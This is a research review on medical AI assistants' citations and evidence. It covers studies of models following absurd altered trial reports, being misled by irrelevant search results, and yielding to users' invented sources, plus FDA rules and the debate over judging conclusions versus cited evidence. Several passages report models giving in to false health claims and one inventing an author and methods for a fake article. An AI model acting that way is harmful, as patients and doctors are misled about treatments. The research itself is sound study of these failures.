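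Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, internally represented the word "toaster" as it processed altered reports about a toaster. After about six mentions, the representation resembled those of medical treatments. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated sentences from trial reports, so the model was responding to how the altered reports used the word. However, this case study covered only one word in one model.

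Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then received that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies made the models more likely to detect the problem, but the models still tended to follow the reports. They think a solution probably requires changing how developers train models.

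High adherence is a failure here because the reports conflict with much stronger evidence. If a report states that a toxic dose of heroin improved patients' health, an answer that repeats this finding is perfectly supported. A doctor would conclude that something was wrong with the report, since existing medical knowledge about heroin outweighs the two or so trials that accompany a typical question. A check that compares only the claim and the source can't use that knowledge.

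But not every case of adherence was a mistake. A model can't rule out that "blirbex" is a new drug, and doctors do test old drugs on new conditions. The original answer was "no difference" for 46% of the questions, and that answer can still be correct for a bowling ball, which would work no better than a placebo. The questions were also about what the studies showed, so a model could reasonably report the findings without endorsing them.

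Mo and colleagues say that they aren't prescribing how models should respond to all such contexts, and that following the supplied text is usually desirable. They are concerned that the models followed it even when it was dangerous or absurd. Today's strongest models might do better, since most of those tested were small or from 2025 or earlier. However, a forged trial of a plausible drug would be much harder to recognise than a trial of a toaster.

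### Irrelevant search results

Many health assistants find their sources by searching, so their evidence depends on what the search returns. Kim and colleagues had nine medical students and nine doctors in training trace the evidence from the search to the final answer. The study used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with a list of facts that an adequate answer must include. A search program returned 16 passages per question from research papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, answered every question with and without the passages.

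The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the essential facts. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
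| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Answers with no factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in the share of complete answers with retrieval | −2.5 points | −2.0 points |

GPT-4o's fall from 68.0% to 62.0% is a difference of only 12 answers out of 200, and Llama's fall is a difference of two. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were factual. The results are therefore weak evidence that retrieval made the answers less accurate, but better evidence that it didn't help.

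Retrieval also affected what the models left out. When the search found the evidence for an essential fact and Llama cited it, Llama's coverage of such facts rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. When the search missed the evidence, coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%, so Llama was apparently omitting facts it would have included without the retrieved passages.

This kind of search also made a newer model, GPT-5.4, less accurate, by 5.0 percentage points on 1,278 published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues then used the model's draft answer as the search query and filtered out passages that seemed irrelevant, which reduced the loss to 1.0 point compared with no search. They suggest that strong models already contain most of the information such a search finds, so it helps them little but can still mislead them. They did not test commercial tools such as OpenEvidence, which may search better.

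The experts judged passages by comparing them with the essential facts, not with the model's sentences, so a passage they counted as irrelevant could still support the sentence that cited it. An answer could therefore get a high support score but lack the information the patient most needed.

### False sources from the user

Sometimes the bad evidence comes from the person asking. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 500 consumer health questions, across 1.2 million trials. They wrote a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked it. A simulated user made the claim either in the first question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The user either gave no source or cited an invented journal article or guidelines from an invented organisation. The table shows how often the models gave in to the false claim.

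| When the user made the false claim | No source | Invented article | Invented guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

Invented sources made the models more likely to give in to the user's claim when the sources came with the first question, but less likely when they came in a later challenge. This may be because a model that has already answered can concentrate on the challenge. Ping and colleagues analysed the reasoning of two models and found that 24.1% of the sentences assessed the user's claim and evidence when invented sources came later, compared with 18.2% when they came first. In one trial where the source came first, the model did not recognise that the article was invented and made up an author and methods for it.

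The pattern didn't hold for every model. When challenged after a correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B gave in 7.91% of the time without an invented article and 12.55% of the time with one. Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions lowered the overall rate of giving in from 3.73% to 1.34% for claims in the first question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% for later challenges.

On treatment questions, the models gave in 3.32% of the time overall. The study didn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. One of the five tested models also graded all the responses, though its grades closely matched those of human raters.

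An evaluator who looked up the invented article would find that it doesn't exist. But an automated judge that compared the answer only with what the user supplied could mark the false claim as supported.

### What a better source rating would catch

Some of these failures come from faults in the source, so a better rating of source adequacy would catch them. Others come from how the assistant selects or uses its sources.

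| Failure | Would a better source rating catch it? |
|---|---|
| The paper has been retracted | Yes, if the rating includes a lookup of retraction status |
| The evidence is weak or outdated, as with sacituzumab govitecan | Yes, if the rater considers study design and looks for later trials and withdrawals |
| The trial studied different patients, as with olaparib | Yes, but only if the rater knows the relevant facts about the person asking |
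| The assistant counts one trial twice | Only if the rater looks at all the sources together and checks which trial each came from |
| The assistant leaves out contrary studies, as with vitamin D | No. The evaluator has to search for them or compare the conclusion with a systematic review |
| The advice goes beyond the finding, as with ibuprofen | No. Someone has to judge whether the advice follows |
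| The assistant misapplies a current guideline | No. Someone has to judge the recommendation itself |

Most source ratings would fail to detect the altered reports in MedCounterFact. The reports kept the design, size and date of the original trials, so a rating based on those features would be as high for a randomised trial of mustard gas as for the real trial. To reject the altered report, an evaluator would have to notice that its conclusion was medically absurd.

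Ratings based on a publisher's authority have a similar weakness. The US government promises that its chatbot, America.gov, gives "simple answers only from official government sources". In September 2026, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, and it got some of them wrong.

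## What patients and clinicians do with citations

One argument for scoring citations is that patients who can't judge the advice can at least check its sources. That argument holds only if people open the sources and understand them. Most research on whether they do is about general questions rather than health, but it suggests that people usually don't open the sources.

### Whether citations raise trust

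In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment with 303 people. Each person asked a website ten questions on any topic, got short answers from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got no citations, some got one per answer and some got five. The citations were either real search results for the answer or links taken at random from other participants' questions.

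Trust averaged 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain of about 0.4 points is around a sixth of the typical spread in ratings, and going from one citation to five added almost nothing. The effect is also less certain than the paper reports, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as independent.

Ding and colleagues conclude that random citations also raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. However, participants saw each citation as a bare number unless they moved the mouse over it to show the link, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. In the other answers, random and valid citations looked the same, so most of the gap between the two increases probably reflects which people happened to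 be in each group.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence on false citations. In the study, 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about politics and the economy. Reference links significantly raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. But links had no significant effect on trust for the one question a patient might ask, which was how often adults need vaccines. An effect is harder to detect for one question than for nine together, so links may still affect trust in health answers.

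*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 US adults who used AI each saw one chatbot answer to a gardening, maths or medical question. The answer came with sources, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. These additions had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever accompanied them, so citations may raise trust less in health than in the general experiments.

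### How often people check

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine chatbots' answers on subjects such as science and sport.

Two other studies were about health. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, but the linked pages were accurate. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer, so they had some reason to check. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language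 Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information.

| Study | Subject | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | All Google searches | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits to pages with an Overview |
| Ding and colleagues | Any question | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers, and 42.1% of people at least once |
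| Ouyang and Narechania | General knowledge | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, which had the most engagement |
| Degachi and colleagues | Coffee and heart health | Opening a linked source | 33.3% of people at least once |
| Yun and Bickmore | Health | Reporting that they had cross-checked a chatbot's information | 19.4% of chatbot users |
| Warren and colleagues, survey of 1,000 US AI users | Any question | Reporting that they verify chatbot answers | 94.7% sometimes, 1.4% always |

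These rates differ partly because the studies count different things. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the same mouse movements give a rate of 9.8% when counted by answer and 42.1% when counted by person. The 1% for Google covers every kind of search, including ones where nobody would need a source. That figure may also be too low, because the researchers looked up the cited links in April, after the searches took place, and Google may have changed some of them by then.

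People can also check an answer without opening its sources. In Warren and colleagues' survey, the most common ways of checking included looking for more information elsewhere online. People can also notice or read a source label without clicking it, as Cho and Lim (2026) point out in *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*. They tracked the eyes of 23 students reading simulated chatbot answers. The students noticed sources almost immediately when they appeared as cards above the text, and took longest to notice them when they appeared as bare links. The layout made no detectable difference to how much the students said they trusted the answer.

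Yun and Bickmore's survey is the most relevant to patients, but it is small. Twelve of the chatbot users said they had cross-checked the information and 30 (48.4%) said they had followed the advice, so at least 18 followed it without reporting a cross-check. With so few people, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 31%, and the share who follow the advice from 36% to 61%.

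Both rates were lower for chatbots than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People were apparently more cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice, but they didn't check it more often.

### Why people don't check, and whether it helps

Checking a citation takes time, and the source may be behind a paywall, in another language or too technical. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is this hard, citations may work as a cue to stop looking. They haven't tested the idea, and some evidence is against it. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on answers with reference links than on answers without them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of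 five citation numbers than over a single one.

People who checked citations in that experiment also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues suggest that doubt led people to check, though what people found could also have lowered their trust. If doubt is what prompts checking, citations offer little protection against a wrong answer that sounds right, because few people will check it.

Checking sources seems to help those who do it. According to Degachi and colleagues' summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who clicked on sources were more accurate and better at deciding when to rely on the model. Warren and colleagues add that checking didn't completely stop people from relying on wrong answers. People who click may also be more careful in general, which would make checking look more effective than it is.

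A more convenient format might lead more people to check citations. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who tended to prefer excerpts from a source to a link alone because excerpts take less effort to verify. Assistants could provide such excerpts by quoting the source verbatim beside each claim. Changing the chatbot's tone is less promising. Degachi and colleagues found that people returned to the source pages more often with a friendly chatbot than with a scientific-sounding one, but didn't answer the questions more accurately.

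### Judging advice without checking it

People can sometimes recognise bad medical advice without looking anything up. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), people trusted a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice about two points less than its accurate advice.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people true and false health information. Participants could generally tell the two apart, but they found the false information more credible when it was presented as a chatbot's response or in an online forum than as a news article.

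People's stated priorities for an answer may also differ from what satisfies them. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 191 caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers about children's infections. They initially ranked accuracy and credibility as most important, but their satisfaction depended most on how useful the answer seemed. Although they valued credible references, a high satisfaction rating is weak evidence that an answer is correct or well supported.

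Patients might instead learn from experience which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this outside health in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

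When participants found out after each conversation whether their answer was right, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. These chatbots were trying to persuade people, so the rates may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

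Patients often get little feedback on treatment advice. Someone who takes a statin can't see the heart attack it prevented, and someone who wrongly refuses one may feel well for years. For decisions like this, a patient's own experience is unlikely to be a substitute for checking the advice.

### Clinicians

Doctors can judge a study better than most patients can, and US regulators treat a doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation as a safeguard. But citations that appear to support an answer can mislead doctors too, as they did in the CORA study. The study required physicians to judge the citations, so it doesn't show how often a doctor in a busy clinic would open them.

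Checking every reference in an AI answer could take a doctor longer than many appointments last. In the audit of ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines, each answer had about eight references. If a doctor needed two minutes to find each paper and locate the relevant passage, checking one answer would take about 16 minutes. The two minutes is an assumption and doesn't include time to judge the quality of the study. A doctor could save time by checking only the claim that the decision depends on, but would then miss errors elsewhere in the answer.

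How an assistant presents itself may also affect how much wrong advice health workers accept. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several versions of a chatbot with ASHAs, community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, the workers accepted 90.5% of the correct advice from the Health-Dept-Bot version and only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. With another version, they accepted correct and incorrect advice at nearly the same rate. The researchers attribute the difference to Health-Dept-Bot's interface, which they say slowed the workers down. The counts were probably small, since one acceptance out of eleven would give 9.1%.

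### When people misuse a correct answer

Even a correct answer may not help the person who receives it. ScienceAlert describes a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots working alone gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots were right less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. The task was to identify a medical condition, so the gap could differ for treatment questions.

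A score based on the answer alone can't show how many patients would make the right decision. Test questions usually include the facts that matter, but a patient has to work out which facts to mention, then understand the reply and apply it. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong decision, even if the assistant answered the test question correctly.

Degachi and colleagues describe a participant who made a mistake at the last step. The chatbot had correctly listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, but the participant reasoned that these could cause dizziness and wrongly added it to the list. Another participant relied on the chatbot's incorrect figure but still answered the question correctly by treating 500 mg as close enough to 600 mg.

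If people's decisions are this much less accurate than the answers they receive, a model that scores a few points higher on a benchmark won't necessarily help patients more. A slightly less accurate assistant could do better if it asked for missing details and gave clearer instructions. Citation scores have the same limitation, because even perfect citations can't correct a misunderstanding if the patient never opens them.

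Researchers could test whether citations protect patients by randomly assigning people to see the same treatment answers with or without citations, making some of the answers wrong, and recording what people decide to do. Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral, and Warren and colleagues all randomised people in a similar way, but they measured what people thought of the answers instead of what treatment they would choose.

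## Which criterion should govern

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that proven accuracy is enough to justify trusting medical AI, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Others, including the SourceCheckup researchers, argue that AI systems must be able to substantiate their medical answers. A compromise is to prioritize one criterion or the other depending on the type of question and who is asking it.

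### The case for the conclusion

Patients act on an answer's conclusion. A heart attack survivor who starts a statin gets the same protection whether the trial cited for it is real or invented. An evaluator who fails the answer with the invented trial, but passes one that advises against a statin and accurately cites the dialysis trial, has preferred the more harmful advice.

One of the SourceCheckup team's own examples supports judging answers by clinical correctness. The team's *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes an answer from GPT-4 with web search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and need less energy. The team presents this as an error that could matter greatly. But American resuscitation guidelines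 have given 360 joules as the dose for monophasic machines, so a rescuer who had one and followed the answer would have done the right thing. The danger is that a rescuer with a biphasic machine might overlook the word "monophasic" and follow the answer too.

Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. People took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood. At other times, doctors and researchers have trusted plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials later showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and vitamin A would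 prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial of people at high risk, those who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death.

Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that doctors should use whichever system performs best in tests, because choosing a less accurate one that is easier to explain would lead to more deaths. Some call that choice a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

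The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a theoretical basis in 2021. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Few people could explain how a thermometer works, but it gives them good reason to believe they have a fever. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can likewise be justified in believing an opaque system's output if they have good evidence that the system is reliable, such as validation tests and a record of successful use.

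Explanations can also mislead. In the same year, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current methods of explaining medical AI can't be relied on for decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation instead. One such method highlights the part of an X-ray that most influenced the software. The highlighted area may contain both a tumour and healthy tissue, and a doctor will tend to assume that the software responded to the tumour. Citations can mislead in a similar way, since a model may cite a document it didn't use and most readers never open it.

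### Where citations differ from explanations

These arguments are about how software reaches its output. Only some of them apply to citations, because a citation usually refers to the public evidence for a treatment.

The argument from aspirin and lithium doesn't show that treatment answers can do without cited evidence. Doctors can prescribe lithium without knowing how it works because trials have shown that it works, and a good citation would point to those trials. The history of breast surgery is a reason to prefer evidence of results to a plausible theory, but it doesn't support advice that comes with neither.

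The argument from reliability applies better here. If a model has given correct advice in nearly all of a large and realistic set of cases, a doctor has some reason to believe its next answer, even without a reference. A patient who trusts an experienced pharmacist reasons in much the same way.

The objection that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer applies only partly to cited evidence. A highlighted X-ray is useful mainly as a clue to what the software did, so it loses most of its value if the clue is misleading. But a sound trial that applies to the patient is a good reason to give the treatment even if the model didn't use it.

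A developer can add citations to an accurate model's answers without changing the advice, whereas making a model's workings clear may require building a simpler and less accurate model. Requiring citations makes the advice worse only if the assistant withholds correct advice that it can't source, or if the search for sources misleads it.

Hatherley and his coauthors defend interpretable systems on practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't, and an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Doctors may also ignore accurate assistants that give no sources. But if references make advice more persuasive, they do so even when the advice is wrong, as the physicians who used CORA found.

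### The case for the evidence

Unlike an evaluator running a benchmark, a person with a real question has no answer key. Knowing that an assistant is right 95% of the time doesn't help them tell whether a particular answer is wrong. A citation gives them something to check. The SourceCheckup team makes this argument in Stanford HAI's article. They acknowledge that ChatGPT diagnosed a four-year-old boy's chronic illness after more than a dozen doctors had failed to, but suggest that for every such child, invented information may mislead many more patients. They also suggest that references let doctors and patients guard against it.

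However, checking helps only if readers reject enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones they reject by mistake. Suppose that readers who check the sources reject 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the value of checking depends on the assistant's accuracy:

| Per 100 answers | Assistant right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
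|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that readers reject | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Right answers that readers reject | 4 | 4.75 | 4.95 |
| Checking is worthwhile if following a wrong answer is at least this many times as harmful as rejecting a right one | 0.3 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

For a heart attack survivor, following a wrong "no" and rejecting a right "yes" do the same harm, because either way the person goes without a statin. With these rates, checking would help that person if the assistant were right 80% of the time, but not if it were right 95% of the time. The argument for relying on readers to check therefore gets weaker as assistants improve, but it still holds for a very accurate assistant when following a wrong answer could kill and rejecting a right one would only delay relief.

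Supporters of judging answers by cited evidence can also appeal to how doctors define good practice. In 1996, David Sackett and colleagues defined evidence-based medicine as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious" use of the best current evidence in decisions about individual patients. "Explicit" suggests that doctors should be able to say what their evidence is. But Sackett and colleagues also wrote that doctors need clinical expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to a patient at all, and that some treatments for otherwise fatal conditions don't need randomised trials. By that standard, quoting the dialysis trial accurately to a heart attack survivor would be poor practice, and recommending adrenaline for anaphylaxis without such trials would be good practice. Their definition therefore supports judging whether an answer's sources are adequate, but gives little support to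 a score that checks only whether the sources exist and match the claims.

Clinicians also have reason to want evidence because they remain answerable for what they prescribe. A doctor whose patient is harmed has to explain the decision to the patient, and perhaps to a court, and an assistant's benchmark score would do little to justify it. Doctors already act on laboratory results they can't reproduce, which is the usual objection to requiring evidence. But laboratories have to validate each test for its particular purpose, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question.

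#### Right answers that may not last

A correct answer can also come from a method that will fail for another patient. An assistant that relies on an invented trial to recommend statins would give a heart attack survivor the right advice, but it might give the same advice to someone on dialysis, for whom the benefit of starting a statin is doubtful.

Those who favor judging answers by clinical correctness can reply that luck matters little over many questions. A model that guessed between two options would have practically no chance of getting 90 out of 100 right. Such a score rules out pure guessing, but not a shortcut that works on the test and fails elsewhere. In one case, software trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction fitted the records because hospitals usually sent these patients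 straight to intensive care. A doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have discharged people in great danger.

The software in this case accurately predicted deaths under the usual care, so defenders of opaque AI argue that the mistake would have been to use it for a task on which nobody had validated it. This is a good argument for software with one narrow task, but it is less convincing for a general assistant, because patients can ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

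Scoring citations wouldn't necessarily expose a shortcut, though, because the model could attach a relevant trial after reaching its answer. This argument is therefore a stronger reason to test whether the model used the evidence it cites than to check whether that evidence matches its claims.

#### Consent

A patient who chooses between reasonable treatments on false evidence, as in the blood pressure example, hasn't given fully informed consent. Early prostate cancer is a more serious case. In a British trial of 1,643 men with the disease, about 3% had died of it after 15 years, with similar rates after surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. Surgery more often left men with leaking urine and erection problems. A man who chose surgery because an assistant cited an invented trial in which surgery halved deaths would have agreed to a reasonable treatment without understanding the alternatives.

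In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) accept that doctors may come to have a duty to follow AI systems that are more accurate than they are. But they argue that if doctors can't understand how a system reached its conclusion, they can't share its reasons with patients or discuss them together. Consent is also prominent in writing about patients' chatbots. In *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies of older models, such as GPT-4, and found that the legal discussion centred on consent and liability.

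Someone who puts conclusions first can accept almost all of this and still deny that citations are essential. The man with prostate cancer needs true figures for each option, but an answer can give them without citing a source. The consent argument shows that an evaluator should look beyond the final recommendation, but mainly to check whether the claims are true rather than whether the cited sources support them. Citations matter to consent because they let patients and their doctors check the figures.

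### Good decisions and bad outcomes

Correct conclusions and good outcomes are easy to confuse. A person who takes a statin on good advice may still have another heart attack, and someone who wrongly refuses the drug may live to 95.

People tend to judge medical decisions by how they turn out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case was a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students learned either that the operation had succeeded or that the man had died. They later rated the same decision with the other result. These are the average ratings for that case and a similar one about liver surgery:

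| Operation and decision-maker | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, chosen by the physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, chosen by the patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, chosen by the physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, chosen by the patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The odds were the same in the version where the man lived and the one where he died, so the result gave no new information about whether the decision had been wise. Judged by life expectancy, the heart operation was a good bet in both versions. Without it, the man could expect ten more years. With it, he could expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, even if only survivors gained the extra five.

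The original experiment was very small, but later work supports it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded, a large effect. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate for this group is imprecise.

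Experts can make the same mistake. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) wrote two versions of each of 21 anaesthesia cases, identical except for how badly the patient was injured. Anaesthetists were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

Evaluators who score only conclusions mostly avoid the same bias, even though they reward the right result whatever the reasoning. They take the right answer from a guideline or exam key, which is based on what doctors know in advance, not on what later happens to the patient. They would count the bypass as correct whether or not the man survived.

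But the critic is right that a conclusion score doesn't measure the quality of the thinking behind each decision, which is what Baron and Hershey asked about. A doctor who recommended the bypass after tossing a coin would match the answer key as well as one who had weighed the odds.

Baron and Hershey also say it is reasonable to judge a decision by its result when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result is then a clue to a bad decision. It is also reasonable when the judge can learn from a series of similar decisions. Both conditions apply to language models, since evaluators often can't tell what evidence a model relied on and can test it on thousands of questions. A long record of correct conclusions is therefore fair evidence about a model, and so is a randomised trial that compares the health of patients who did and didn't use it, but one patient's outcome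 is very weak evidence.

### Evidence that professionals can review

US law gives evidence a specific role in deciding which health software is regulated as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions. One is that it is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The other three are that it works with medical information, supports health professionals' decisions and doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

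FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, is the current, non-binding guidance on these conditions. One of its examples is software that ranks cancer drugs for a particular patient. To meet the review condition, the software identifies the full reports of the studies it relies on, summarises each study's size, outcome measures and comparison group, states whether it was randomised, and shows which studies most closely match the patient. This is a much higher standard than a list of links, and is close to what this report calls source adequacy. The FDA also recommends describing how well the software performed in validation studies, so it doesn't treat sources as a complete substitute for evidence of accuracy.

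Software for urgent decisions remains a device under FDA oversight. It can't meet the review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. In effect, the law lets a professional's review replace some official scrutiny only when the professional has time to do the review.

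An advocate of judging answers by clinical correctness could object that the legal test is whether software is intended to enable review, not whether anyone carries it out. A busy doctor might accept a well-referenced recommendation without opening the cited studies. The rules are also unclear for developers. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the version issued that January, the guidance didn't address how chatbots for clinicians could meet the conditions.

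Software that gives patients treatment recommendations gets no such exclusion, however good its sources. FDA guidance classes it as a device, though the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. The agency has not settled how this applies to general chatbots. In August 2026, it released a discussion paper on generative AI, but the paper doesn't resolve which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

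For products that do count as devices, the paper puts more weight on tested performance. The approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A developer would first test the product's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists several ways to confirm this, including running the product on real patients' data and having clinicians judge its output. The FDA is only gathering comments, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance.

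### Deciding by case

The conclusion score is an estimate of whether following the advice would help, and the evidence score of whether a reader could find out why it should. It may therefore make sense to vary their weights from case to case.

Peng and Feng propose something similar, with tiers of safeguards based on how much harm an action could do. For general definitions, they would require a dated list of sources. For self-management and prevention, each claim would have its own source, and the assistant would point out disagreements between sources. For medication, pregnancy and emergencies, they would require verified current guidance and either human review or a direct referral. Users asking about these shouldn't act on the AI's answer alone. Peng and Feng haven't tested these tiers. Most of the treatment questions in this report would fall into the highest-risk tier, so the tiers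 don't help much in choosing between the criteria. It is more useful to consider how settled the evidence is, how much time there is and who is asking.

If someone's throat is closing after a bee sting, the assistant should tell them to use their adrenaline injector and call an ambulance. Clinical correctness should govern here, because nobody should be reading references at that moment. Those who favor judging answers by cited evidence can accept this if the developer has checked the instruction against current guidance beforehand. They would still reject an answer that cited an invented trial, because the person may reread it later when deciding whether to keep carrying an injector. Those who favor judging by correctness would reject any rule that made the assistant withhold the instruction until it had found a source.

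Statins are a settled treatment after a heart attack, so evaluators have a well-founded answer key, and a wrong conclusion could shorten the patient's life by years. Clinical correctness should therefore take priority over cited evidence, which mainly shows how large the benefit is. Supporters of judging by correctness would object to marking down a correct answer for lacking a citation. Supporters of judging by evidence would reply that settled advice can change, as it did for aspirin, and that a citation with a date helps readers notice when it has.

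Surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring can all be reasonable for early prostate cancer, so a score based only on an answer's conclusion can't distinguish a good explanation of the choice from a bad one. The cited evidence should carry more weight here, especially evidence on the size of each benefit and harm. People who favor judging by evidence would not give full marks to an answer that merely names an acceptable option. Those who favor judging by clinical correctness would judge the figures by whether they are true, and would still fail a perfectly sourced answer that told every man to have surgery.

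Most patients can't tell whether a trial is sound or applies to them, so they depend more on the assistant being right. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper similarly treats functions for patients as potentially riskier than those for professionals, because patients may not recognise a wrong output. Supporters of judging by cited evidence would agree that patients need accurate advice but deny that this makes false references less serious. Someone who can't recognise an invented trial needs more protection from it, and a patient can take a real source to a pharmacist or doctor who can judge it.

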